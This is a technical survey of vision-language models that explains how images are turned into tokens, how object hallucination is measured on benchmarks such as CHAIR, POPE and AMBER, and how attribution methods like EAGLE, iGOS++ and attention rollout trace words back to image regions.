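# Visual attribution maps and latent steering for interpreting and correcting vision-language models

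## How a vision-language model turns an image into words, and how its errors are counted

A vision-language model (also called a VLM, LVLM or MLLM) is a language model that takes an image and text as input and generates text. It can caption a photograph, read a scanned page or answer a question about a chart. These models still sometimes describe things that are not in the image. Researchers call this hallucination and have mostly studied object hallucination, in which the model names an object that is absent.

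Attribution and latent steering are two families of methods for finding the causes of errors inside the model and correcting them there. Attribution estimates which parts of the image influenced a given word. Latent steering changes the model's internal activations while it writes. Both work with values the model computes as it turns pixels into words, a process illustrated here with an invented example. A photograph shows a bowl of oranges on a kitchen counter, with no knife in view. A user asks for a short description, and the model writes "a bowl of oranges next to a knife".

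### From pixels to visual tokens

According to *LRCP* (2026), most current models consist of a vision encoder, followed by a connector and a large language model. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that much hallucination research still uses, is the easiest to follow. It takes the kitchen photograph at 336 × 336 pixels and cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide, giving a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches. Its vision encoder comes from CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. It also combines information across patches, so the vector for a patch on the rim of the bowl reflects what lies around it too.

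The connector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the first LLaVA, whose connector was a single matrix that multiplied every image vector. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and got better results. The connector outputs one visual token per patch, a vector of the same length as those that stand for words. The language model handles it like any other token. For the kitchen photograph, the model's input holds 576 visual tokens, the tokens of the request and any words it has written so far.

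Later models compress the image more. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, an open model from Google, cuts an 896 × 896 pixel image into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore covers a square of 56 × 56 pixels. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges every 2 × 2 block of image features into one token. It also takes features from three depths of the vision encoder and adds them directly to the activations of the language model's first three layers, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

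Compression matters for attribution because a map that scores visual tokens makes sense only if each token still corresponds to a place in the image. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that in LLaVA, information about an object sits mostly in the visual tokens at the object's location, and that the language model seems to extract it in the middle and later layers. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It or Not?*, suspect that this link between token and place holds only for models that, like LLaVA, preserve the layout of the patches. Merging tokens can weaken this link, and their maps were less clear on models that compress visual tokens.

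### From visual tokens to the next word

The language model is a stack of layers, 32 of them in the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5. At each layer every position in the sequence has a vector, called its hidden state or activation. A layer updates the hidden state in two steps. Attention brings in information from other positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network, reworks the vector at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, the hidden state after layer *l* is

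$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + x_l$$

where $h_{l-1}$ is the hidden state from the layer below, $a_l$ the output of attention and $x_l$ the output of the MLP. The two outputs are

$$a_l = \sum_{k=1}^{H} Q_l^k A_l^k V_l^k, \qquad x_l = W_l^{\text{out}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_l^{\text{in}}(a_l + h_{l-1})\right)$$

The sum runs over *H* attention heads. For each head, $A$ contains the weights that determine how much each position draws from each other position, $V$ holds the information they draw, and $Q$ projects the weighted mixture back to the size of the hidden state. The MLP applies a matrix, then a nonlinear function σ, then a second matrix.

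Attention works only backwards. A causal mask sets the weight on all later positions to zero, so the prediction that follows "next to a" can draw on the image, the request and the words up to that point. To make the prediction, the model multiplies the last hidden state by an unembedding matrix, which yields one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose the model gives "knife" a probability of 0.31 and "cup" 0.22. It takes the likeliest token, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

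$$P(y \mid I, T) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid I, T, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *I* is the image, *T* the request and $y_t$ the token at step *t*.

Researchers often want the probability of an existing sentence, which they measure with teacher forcing. They feed the model the fixed text and record the probability it assigns to each successive token, whether or not it would have generated that token. One pass through the model is enough for the whole sentence because the causal mask hides later words. This lets researchers compare the probability of "knife" given the original photograph and given an altered one, while keeping every other word the same.

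### Where a word can come from

In that formula, each word depends on the image, the request and the earlier words, but the output doesn't show which of them produced a given word. "Oranges" probably comes mostly from the visual tokens over the bowl. "Knife" might come from the image too, if the encoder gave a shiny spoon handle a knife-like vector. It could just as well come from the text, because sentences about bowls of fruit on kitchen counters often go on to mention knives. A model's language prior is its tendency to predict a word from the text alone, whatever the image shows. The usual order of training favors this prior. The Qwen Team, for instance, started with a finished language model and at first trained only the connector, so the model had learned how sentences continue well before it received any images.

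Evidence for language priors predates today's models. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied captioning systems built on small recurrent networks. They compared the captioners' mistakes with the predictions of two other models, one trained to predict objects from the image alone and one trained to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. One captioner produced "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture with no fork. The image-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the text-only model ranked "fork" first. When the researchers removed components from one captioner step by step, the versions that hallucinated more also made mistakes more like the text-only model's.

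An error of this kind can also lead to others in the same caption, such as an invented chair after an invented cat. Rohrbach and colleagues ran the same captioner with and without a block on naming absent objects and compared the captions. After the point where the unblocked version named an absent object, the remaining words differed 47.3% of the time.

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found a related pattern in four of the first vision-language models built on large language models. They used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects that was the source of much of the models' training data. About half of the invented objects were among the ten most common types in COCO. In photographs with a dining table, more than half of the invented objects were among the ten types that most often appear with one.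 These results are consistent with a language prior but don't prove it, since a visible table could raise the probability of "chair" through the visual tokens alone.

The request can also lead the model to report an object that isn't in the image. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) showed LLaVA an image of a parked motorcycle in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* and asked for the rider's gender. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman.

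An attribution map is meant to separate these cases, at least where the image is concerned. It gives every image region a score that estimates how much the region influenced one chosen output token. High scores for "knife" over the spoon handle would suggest that the model misread the spoon, while low scores everywhere would suggest that the error came from the text. This diagnosis depends on the map's faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model used rather than what a person finds plausible. A map for "oranges" that neatly covers the bowl looks convincing but may still misrepresent what the model used.

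Steering is an intervention that changes a model's hidden states during generation but not its weights. A researcher chooses a vector, called the steering direction, multiplies it by a number, called the steering strength, and adds the result to the hidden states at one or more layers. In the kitchen example, the aim is to find a direction that makes "knife" less probable without changing the probability of "oranges". The same intervention may also make the model name fewer objects overall, including ones that are in the image. Evaluating a steering method therefore requires counting the objects that captions omit as well as those they invent.

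### Counting the errors

Papers on reducing hallucination mostly report the same few benchmarks. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) names CHAIR, POPE and AMBER as the standard ones.

CHAIR stands for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance and comes from Rohrbach and colleagues. A program extracts the objects that a caption mentions and compares them with a list of the objects in the image. It covers only the 80 object types that COCO labels. A synonym list maps "player" to "person", and a special rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The list of true objects combines COCO's labels with the objects that people named in their own captions of the same image, because either source alone misses some objects and makes correct captions look wrong. Two scores result, and lower is better for both:

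$$\text{CHAIR-S} = \frac{\text{captions with at least one absent object}}{\text{all captions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR-I} = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

If ten captions mention 50 objects in total and three of the captions include an object that is not in the image, CHAIR-S is 3/10, or 30%. If two of those three captions mention one absent object each and the third mentions two, there are four absent objects, and CHAIR-I is 4/50, or 8%. The kitchen caption mentions a bowl, an orange and a knife, all COCO object types. It would count as one faulty caption for CHAIR-S and add three mentioned objects and one absent object to the counts for CHAIR-I.

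Neither score measures what a caption leaves out, so "A kitchen" would get a perfect zero on both. Many papers therefore add object recall, the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions. If the list for the kitchen photograph contains a bowl, an orange, a sink and an oven, the caption's recall is 2/4, or 50%, with or without "next to a knife". Recall is one measure of informativeness, which is how much of the image's content an answer mentions.

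Papers now usually run CHAIR on long descriptions. The protocol in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, prompts the model for a detailed description and allows up to 512 new tokens. This limit greatly affects the score. Chen and colleagues measured a CHAIR-S of 20.2% for unmodified LLaVA-1.5 with a limit of 64 tokens and 47.8% with 512.

POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation of Li and colleagues, replaces the caption with yes/no questions such as "Is there a knife in the image?". The original version uses 500 COCO images and asks six questions about each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The random setting picks the absent objects by chance, the popular setting picks the most frequent objects in the dataset, and the adversarial setting picks those that most often occur together with the objects in the image. A knife would be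 a likely adversarial choice for the kitchen photograph. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models Li and colleagues tested, answered 88.7% of the random questions correctly, 81.4% of the popular ones and 74.4% of the adversarial ones. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a later version with 27,000 questions drawn from three datasets.

Besides accuracy, POPE reports precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right), recall (the share of present objects that receive a "yes") and F1, which combines the two. It also reports how often the model answers "yes", because the other figures are hard to interpret without that rate. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question in the popular setting, which gave it an accuracy of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. A model can therefore score an F1 in the high sixties without distinguishing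 present objects from absent ones.

AMBER contains both kinds of test. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, collected 1,004 images that they expected to lie outside the models' training data, and annotators listed all visible objects, down to carpets and floors. For the captioning part the model receives the instruction "Describe this image." If *R* is the set of recognized objects in a response and *A* the set of annotated ones, then

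$$\text{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|R \cap A|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{Cover} = \frac{|R \cap A|}{|A|}$$

Cover is AMBER's version of object recall. Hal is the share of responses that mention at least one absent object, as in CHAIR-S, and Cog is the share of mentioned objects that annotators had marked in advance as absent but likely to be mentioned by mistake. AMBER computes CHAIR for each response and then averages, while the original CHAIR-I pools the objects from all responses first, so the results can differ. If one response mentions two objects and another mentions ten, and one object in each is absent, the average is 30% and the pooled figure is 17%.

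The captioning scores can also rank models differently. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR than Qwen-VL (4.6% against 5.5%) but a higher Hal (30.7% against 23.6%). GPT-4V also covered more of the annotated objects (67.1% against 49.4%), and a response that names more objects has more chances to contain at least one mistake.

AMBER's other part consists of yes/no questions (14,216 by Chen and colleagues' count) about whether objects exist, what attributes they have and whether two objects touch. AMBER computes precision and recall with "no" as the positive class, whereas POPE uses "yes". The original LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly everything, so its recall was 99.8% on POPE's random questions but 21.0% on AMBER.

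MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, uses open-ended questions, partly because they had found that a model's yes/no answers sometimes conflict with its own detailed descriptions. Its 96 questions, each with its own image, cover eight question types (including counting and spatial relations) and twelve topics. Sun and colleagues kept questions on which an early LLaVA model hallucinated. A text-only version of GPT-4 marks the answers. In place of the image, it receives the names of the objects in it and a correct answer written by a person. Marks run from 0 to 6, and 3 or more means the answer contains no hallucination. An uninformative answer without errors gets a 3, one mark more than a very informative answer with a false claim. In a check on two models' answers, GPT-4 agreed with human judges 94% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination. Papers report the average mark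 and the share of answers with a hallucination. With 96 questions, one changed verdict moves that share by about one percentage point.

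## Removing the image, whole or in part, to see what a word depends on

The simplest way to find out whether a word depends on the image is to remove the image and check whether the model still predicts the word. With teacher forcing, this takes only two passes over the same caption, one with the photograph and one with a stand-in that carries no useful information. Hiding only parts of the photograph gives an attribution map.

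### The log-likelihood ratio

The usual measure is the log-likelihood ratio. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, use it to choose which words to explain, as do Chen and colleagues in *Seeing It or Not?*. For the token $y_t$ it is

$$\text{LLR}(y_t) = \log P(y_t \mid I, T, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid \tilde{I}, T, y_{<t})$$

where $\tilde{I}$ is the stand-in for the image *I*, *T* is the request and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. Adding up the ratios of all tokens gives the ratio for the whole answer.

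Suppose another model writes the same caption for the kitchen photograph. It gives "oranges" a probability of 0.60 with the photograph and 0.02 without it, so the photograph makes the word 30 times as likely, and the log ratio is log(0.60/0.02) = log 30, or about 3.4. For "knife" the probabilities are 0.42 and 0.35, so the photograph has little effect, and the log ratio is log 1.2, or about 0.18.

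Both papers keep only the tokens whose ratio exceeds a threshold. In the kitchen caption, a threshold of 3 keeps "oranges" and drops "knife". This is a problem for research on hallucination, because "knife" is the error. A word that comes from the language prior has a low ratio almost by definition, so a tool that maps only the selected tokens may never map it. Chen and colleagues point out that their method can map any token, but someone then has to identify the suspicious word by other means.

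A low ratio can also mislead when a word consists of several tokens. When Xing and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 who had painted a picture, it named Leonardo da Vinci for the original and Vincent van Gogh for a fully blurred copy. But when they gave it the blurred copy together with its original answer, the later tokens of Leonardo's name kept nearly the same probability, because the earlier ones were already in the text. Most tokens in that answer depended little on the image. The first token of an answer has the opposite problem. Its probability often drops sharply without the image, but it mostly determines the sentence's structure, so both papers exclude it.

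Some whole answers barely depend on the image either. Xing and colleagues tested this on MMVP, a set of 300 questions about images that CLIP fails to tell apart. Blurring the image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30% on a quarter of the questions. For Cambrian, a model with several vision encoders, the share was 3.3%.

### What to put in the image's place

The ratio depends on which image replaces the photograph. Xing and colleagues use a heavily blurred copy, while Chen and colleagues use a noise image. A blurred photograph of a kitchen still has an orange smudge in the middle, which may be enough to suggest fruit. If the smudge kept the probability of "oranges" at 0.10 instead of 0.02, the ratio would fall from 3.4 to 1.8, below the threshold of 3. Noise removes the smudge but is unlike any photograph in the model's training data, so probabilities may shift for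 reasons unrelated to the missing oranges.

A plain image in the average colour of the training photographs removes both shapes and layout, though it is also an unusual input. Papers sometimes call a blank replacement image an "all-zero" input, which is ambiguous because preprocessing usually subtracts the average colour. Zeros inserted before that step make a black image, while zeros inserted after it make an average-coloured one.

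Researchers can also leave the image out entirely. For LLaVA-1.5, this removes 576 visual tokens and moves the text after them to earlier positions. The prompt still asks the model to describe an image, so a caption is an odd reply from its first word. The drop in probability then reflects both the missing visual evidence and the unusual prompt. Each way of removing the image leaves a different amount of information and has different side effects, so a threshold chosen for one may not suit another.

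### Deletion and insertion curves

A ratio for the whole image doesn't show which regions matter, so researchers hide the image region by region. They can score a finished map the same way. For a deletion curve, they remove regions from highest-ranked to lowest and record the token's probability after each step. If the highest-ranked regions are the ones the model uses, the probability falls early and the area under the curve is small. For an insertion curve, they start from a blank or blurred image and restore the highest-ranked regions first, and a large area indicates a better map. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits RISE, a 2018 method for image classifiers, with making these curves central to the field.

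Suppose the kitchen photograph has four regions: bowl, spoon, wall and sink. One map for "oranges" ranks them in that order, and the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.15, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 as they are removed in turn. The area under this deletion curve is 0.135. A second map ranks them in reverse, so the bowl is removed last. The probability then falls from 0.60 to 0.59, 0.57, 0.55 and 0.02, and the area is 0.505.

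The deletion and insertion areas are most useful when compared. A random ranking gives the same area for both on average, because removing a random half of the regions and keeping a random half leave the same kind of image. The gap between a map's two areas therefore shows whether it beats chance. However, half-erased images are unusual inputs, which limits what the curves can establish.

### Optimizing a mask: the iGOS++ adaptation

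Methods can also optimize the curves to make a map. iGOS++, a 2021 method for models that output a single score, searches for a mask that does well on both deletion and insertion. A vision-language model outputs a sequence of tokens instead, so Xing and colleagues defined a score *f* as the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens that pass the log-likelihood threshold.

The mask *M* has a value between 0 and 1 for each place in the image. At 1 the photograph stays as it is, and at 0 the blurred stand-in replaces it. The mixed image is

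$$I_M = M \odot I + (1 - M) \odot \tilde{I}$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Swapping the sharp and the blurred places gives the opposite image, $I_{1-M}$. The method then looks for the mask that solves

$$\min_M \; \big[\, f(I_M) - f(I_{1-M}) + g(M) \,\big]$$

The first term is the score after the mask blurs the important places, and this score should be low. The second is the score when only those places stay sharp, and it should be high. The penalty *g* keeps the blurred area small and smooth. The method uses gradients to adjust the mask step by step, and the places where *M* ends up low form the map.

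The original iGOS++ optimizes one mask for deletion and another for insertion and multiplies the two. Xing and colleagues use one mask for both, which cut the average time per sample from 19.1 to 7.4 seconds and made most scores slightly worse. Because the search easily gets stuck in poor solutions, they also add a term to *g* that makes the problem easier at first and then fades. For models that cut an image into crops or use several encoders, they apply the same mask to every version of the image.

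With LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP, the adapted method had an insertion score of 0.811 and a deletion score of 0.366, compared with 0.441 and 0.679 for Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient method. The scores are scaled so that the original image counts as 1 and the stand-in as 0. Xing and colleagues had removed the questions that some of the tested models could answer almost as confidently without the image, which left 35% of MMVP. The scores therefore cover only maps of answers already known to depend on the image.

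Selecting tokens helped only a little. When the score covered the whole answer, insertion on MMVP fell to 0.784 and deletion rose to 0.403, but deletion on another benchmark, MMStar, improved slightly. The choice of stand-in mattered more. Insertion on MMVP was 0.811 with blur, 0.696 with noise and 0.644 with all zeros. Xing and colleagues conclude that blur offers the best balance because it disturbs the input least. But if they drew each curve with the same stand-in they used to make the map, part of the difference may come from the test rather than the maps.

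### EAGLE: ranking regions by search

*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) objects to judging a word by comparing only the full image with no image. As regions are restored to a blank image, a word's probability can rise and then fall, so it may be similar for the blank and full images even though the image matters a great deal. In the kitchen example, the spoon alone might raise the probability of "knife" from 0.35 for the blank image to 0.80, and the rest of the photograph might then lower it to 0.42. The ratio would still be 0.18, even though the model had misread the spoon. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in models such as CLIP, where adding a distracting region can lower the score of the answer under study.

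EAGLE, the method that Chen, Guo and colleagues propose, therefore tests many partial images. It first divides the photograph into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour, whose edges tend to follow those of objects. It then rates any set *S* of these regions in two ways. The insight score measures sufficiency: it is the probability of the chosen token when the model sees only *S*. The necessity score is one minus the probability when the model sees everything except *S*. For a single token, the sum is

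$$F(S) = p(y_t \mid S) + \big(1 - p(y_t \mid V \setminus S)\big)$$

where *V* is the set of all regions and the request and earlier words stay fixed. For a phrase or a whole caption, EAGLE adds up the scores of its tokens. A token that ignores the image adds the same amount for every set and so doesn't affect the ranking, which is why EAGLE needs no threshold for selecting tokens.

The model gives "oranges" a probability of 0.55 when it sees only the bowl and 0.15 when it sees the photograph without the bowl, so the bowl scores 0.55 + (1 − 0.15) = 1.40. For the sink, the two probabilities are 0.03 and 0.59, so it scores 0.44. EAGLE ranks the bowl first, then tries adding each remaining region to those already chosen, keeps the best, and repeats until it has ranked them all. This is a greedy search, since it takes the best next step without checking whether a different start would have led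 to a better set.

The search takes a lot of computation. With 64 regions, it tries 64 sets in the first round, 63 in the second and so on, for a total of 2,080. Each set requires one pass for insight and one for necessity, which makes 4,160 passes. This is close to the 4,092 to 4,255 passes per image that Gu and colleagues counted for greedy search on two vision-language models.

The ranking also yields an influence score, which is meant to separate words that rest on the image from words that rest on the language prior. EAGLE restores the regions in ranked order and adds up how far the probability lies above its lowest point:

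$$I_t = \sum_{r=1}^{|V|} \Big( p(y_t \mid \pi_{:r}) - \min_{j \geq 1} p(y_t \mid \pi_{:j}) \Big)$$

Here $\pi_{:r}$ is the set of the first *r* regions. If "knife" has probabilities of 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.42 as the four regions are added back, its influence score is 0.74. If the word came from the language prior, its probabilities might be 0.36, 0.38, 0.41 and 0.42, for a score of 0.13. The log-likelihood ratio doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

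The formula has its own weakness. It takes the lowest point only over sets with at least one region, so the blank image doesn't count. "Oranges" jumps to 0.55 as soon as the bowl appears, then moves through 0.57 and 0.59 to 0.60. Its score is 0.11, lower than the score for "knife", which comes from the language prior, even though "oranges" depends on the image far more. Counting the blank image's 0.02 as the lowest point would raise the score to 2.23. Using dozens of small regions would reduce the problem because the bowl would return piece by piece, but the problem could remain for an object that fits inside one superpixel.

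### EAGLE against LLaVA-CAM and iGOS++

Chen, Guo and colleagues compared EAGLE with the iGOS++ adaptation and with LLaVA-CAM, which builds a map from gradients and activations. For captions of COCO images, with scores averaged over all the words, they found:

| Model | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | GPU memory | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.530 | 0.532 | 37 GB | 15 s |
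| | iGOS++ | 0.529 | 0.517 | 48 GB | 36 s |
| | EAGLE | 0.597 | 0.455 | 16 GB | 258 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.561 | 0.546 | 47 GB | 22 s |
| | iGOS++ | 0.560 | 0.507 | 97 GB | 63 s |
| | EAGLE | 0.701 | 0.460 | 18 GB | 436 s |
| InternVL3.5 4B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.612 | 0.624 | 82 GB | 54 s |
| | iGOS++ | 0.627 | 0.573 | 61 GB | 40 s |
| | EAGLE | 0.767 | 0.465 | 12 GB | 804 s |

EAGLE had the best insertion and deletion curves on every model. On whole captions, LLaVA-CAM's insertion and deletion scores were nearly equal, so its rankings were about as good as random ones. The gap was wider for tokens whose score changes by more than 0.2 when the whole image is removed. For these tokens on LLaVA-1.5, EAGLE scored 0.534 on insertion and 0.281 on deletion, compared with 0.410 and 0.382 for iGOS++. EAGLE's lead was smaller on MMVP questions, where its insertion score on LLaVA-1.5 was 0.796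 against 0.776 for LLaVA-CAM. Chen, Guo and colleagues attribute this to answers that depend more on reasoning and language priors.

They also mapped single words and checked whether the highest-scoring point fell inside the box that annotators had drawn around the named object. On LLaVA-1.5, it fell inside for 81% of EAGLE's maps, 66% of iGOS++'s and 25% of LLaVA-CAM's. This test measures whether a map looks right to a person more than it measures the map's faithfulness.

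EAGLE's advantage on the curves comes partly from ordering regions by nearly the same probabilities that the curves measure. But iGOS++ also optimizes for deletion and insertion, and it did much worse here than in Xing and colleagues' test. On LLaVA-1.5 and MMVP, they reported 0.811 for insertion and 0.366 for deletion. Chen, Guo and colleagues measured 0.583 and 0.578 for the same method, even on the tokens most sensitive to the image. The two teams used different questions, scales and rules for selecting tokens, so their scores can't be compared directly.

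EAGLE needs little memory because it only runs the model forwards, while methods that use gradients must store intermediate results for the backward pass. But the rival methods' memory use can be reduced. When Gu and colleagues reran them with memory-saving settings and smaller images, peak memory for iGOS++ on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 94 GB to 19 GB. EAGLE's slowness is harder to avoid. PhaseWin, a faster search by some of the same researchers, still needs 1,708 passes per image on LLaVA-1.5, down from 4,241, and its insertion score is slightly lower, at 0.749 compared with 0.768.

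### Correcting answers by hiding regions

If a region causes a hallucination, hiding it should correct the answer. Chen, Guo and colleagues tested this on questions that the model had answered wrongly in RePOPE, a version of the POPE questions with corrected labels. When the model wrongly said "yes", EAGLE ranked regions by their effect on the probability of "no", and vice versa. The researchers then deleted regions until the answer changed. They report the average share of regions they had to delete (the Average Minimal Correction Region, or AMCR) and the share of errors corrected by deleting at most 10% of the regions (CSR@10%).

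On LLaVA-1.5, EAGLE had an AMCR of 8.4% and corrected 77.5% of the errors within the 10% limit. The corresponding figures were 47.7% and 37.5% with iGOS++'s maps, and 56.1% and 19.7% with LLaVA-CAM's. EAGLE's results were 14.4% and 73.9% on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and 6.8% and 80.0% on InternVL3.5. Some corrections also suggested what had caused the error. For example, InternVL3.5 answered that a photograph contained no spoon when one lay partly under a fork, and it answered correctly once EAGLE removed the head of the fork.

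These corrections require someone to have already found the error. When a yes/no answer is known to be wrong, the right answer is also known, and EAGLE uses it as the target of its search. The experiment shows that a small change to the image is often enough to reverse a wrong answer, but it doesn't provide a way to detect wrong answers when a model is in use.

Gu and colleagues' TRACE searches for one small set of regions without ranking the rest. Greedy search can miss regions that help only in combination, so TRACE samples sets at random. In each of five rounds, it draws 32 sets of ten regions, keeps the best seven, and makes the regions that recur in those seven more likely to be drawn again. Showing the model only the best set corrected 96% of LLaVA-1.5's errors on RePOPE, at about 22 seconds per image, and 94% of Qwen2.5-VL 3B's, at about 16 seconds.

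This is a looser test than CSR@10%, since ten regions out of 64 leave most of the photograph hidden. A set can correct a false "yes" by omitting everything that resembles the object. Correcting a false "no" is stronger evidence, because the model has to recognize the object in the regions that remain visible. The chosen regions also vary with the size of the set. On 100 images classified by CLIP, the top four regions of TRACE's eight-region sets overlapped by only 43% with the four-region sets it found separately. Some of that variation may come from the random search, but it suggests that several different small sets can support the same answer.

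## Computing a map from attention, gradients and hidden states

EAGLE and similar searches need thousands of passes through the model to explain one word. Methods that need less compute build a map from the attention weights, the gradients of a word's score or the hidden states of the visual tokens. These values come from a forward pass, sometimes with a backward pass added.

### Raw attention

The simplest map takes the attention weights from the position that predicts "knife" to each visual token, averages them over the heads of one layer (often the last) and arranges them on the patch grid. This requires almost no extra computation, but fast attention code such as FlashAttention doesn't return the weights, as Li, Wang and colleagues point out in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025).

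An attention weight measures how much one position draws from another but not how this affects the output. Each weight multiplies a value vector, so a large weight on a vector close to zero adds almost nothing. The weights also don't depend on which word a researcher wants to explain, so two candidate words at the same position, such as "knife" and "cup", get the same map.

Attention becomes harder to interpret in deeper layers, where each position already holds information from many others. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured this on a six-layer text model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each input word in turn and compared how much the prediction changed with the attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five.

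Some recent methods use raw attention, but only from selected heads or layers. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026), which locates evidence in long documents with text and images, selects attention heads by comparing their attention before and after replacing the known evidence. *OmniTrace* (2026) adds up the late-layer attention that a sentence's tokens place on each part of the input, then hides the highest-scoring parts to check that the sentence becomes less probable.

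### Attention rollout

Suppose patch p1 covers the spoon handle in the kitchen photograph, patch p2 covers the counter beside it, and t is the text position that predicts "knife". For simplicity, the model has two layers. In layer 1, t attends to p1 with weight 0.5 and to p2 with weight 0.1, and p2 attends to p1 with weight 0.5. In layer 2, t attends to p1 with weight 0.2 and to p2 with weight 0.4. A map of last-layer attention therefore ranks the counter first, even though p2 already contains information from the spoon after layer 1.

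Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced, follows these indirect routes. It averages the heads of each layer into one matrix *W* and mixes in the identity matrix *I*, because each layer adds its output to the hidden state it received. It then multiplies the matrices of all *L* layers:

$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A} = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

If each position in the example draws the rest of its attention from itself, so that its weights add up to 1, the score for p1 is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.325. The three terms are what t drew directly from p1 in layer 2, what it drew through p2, and what it had already collected from p1 in layer 1. The score for p2 is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.185, so the spoon now ranks first.

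In the verb experiment, rollout raised the top layer's correlation with the blanking test from 0.29 to 0.71. On a pretrained sentiment classifier, where Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with input gradients, the top layer's correlation was only slightly higher with rollout (0.13) than with raw attention (0.09). They also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from each input. The computation required grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, which is about 110 billion for LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens alone.

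Rollout still does not account for the word under study, and it leaves out the value vectors and the MLPs. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats its output as a description of propagation through attention, which may differ from how the hidden states change. Abnar and Zuidema worked with models without causal masks, and they warn that adding such a mask makes rollout favour early tokens, because every later position can draw on them. A vision-language model usually receives image patches row by row, so the top of the photograph would tend to score too high unless researchers correct for this.

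### Weighting attention by gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, make the map specific to one output. They compute the gradient of the output's score with respect to every attention weight, which estimates how much the score would rise if that weight grew slightly. They multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero and average over the *H* heads:

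$$\bar{A}_l = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\nabla A_l^h \odot A_l^h\right)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}_l R$$

The relevance matrix *R* starts as the identity, since each token contains only its own information before the first layer. The rule then updates *R* one layer at a time. For a model like LLaVA, which puts image and text in one sequence, this is the only rule needed. The visual entries in the row for t form the map.

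To run the rule on the two-layer example, suppose every gradient is 1 between different positions and 0 where a position draws from itself. After layer 1, the row for t holds 0.5 for p1 and 0.1 for p2, and the row for p2 holds 0.5 for p1 and 1 for itself. Layer 2 adds 0.2 times the row for p1 and 0.4 times the row for p2:

$$R_{t,p1} = 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.9, \qquad R_{t,p2} = 0.1 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.5$$

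The spoon handle comes first again, but the gradients can change this result in ways that rollout can't reproduce. If drawing on p2 in layer 2 made "knife" less likely, the gradient there would be negative, the 0.4 would become zero, and the scores would be 0.7 and 0.1. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, also removed negative contributions, but it used a more complicated relevance score instead of the attention weights.

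VaLSe, the method that Chen and colleagues present in *Seeing It or Not?*, applies this rule to vision-language models and later uses the maps for steering. Its version is

$$\bar{A}_l = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{y_s}}{\partial A_l^h} \odot A_l^h\right)^{+}, \qquad C^{l+1} = C^l + \bar{A}_l\, C^l$$

where $y_s$ is the word under study, $\mathcal{L}_{y_s}$ its score and *C* the contribution matrix. Chen and colleagues describe the first step as a weighted average, but the formula adds the heads together. This changes more than the scale. If each layer in the example had two identical heads, averaging would leave the scores at 0.9 and 0.5, while adding would double every draw and give 2.2 and 1.0. The route through p2 would supply 36% of the spoon's score instead of 22%, because it passes through two layers and so doubles twice.

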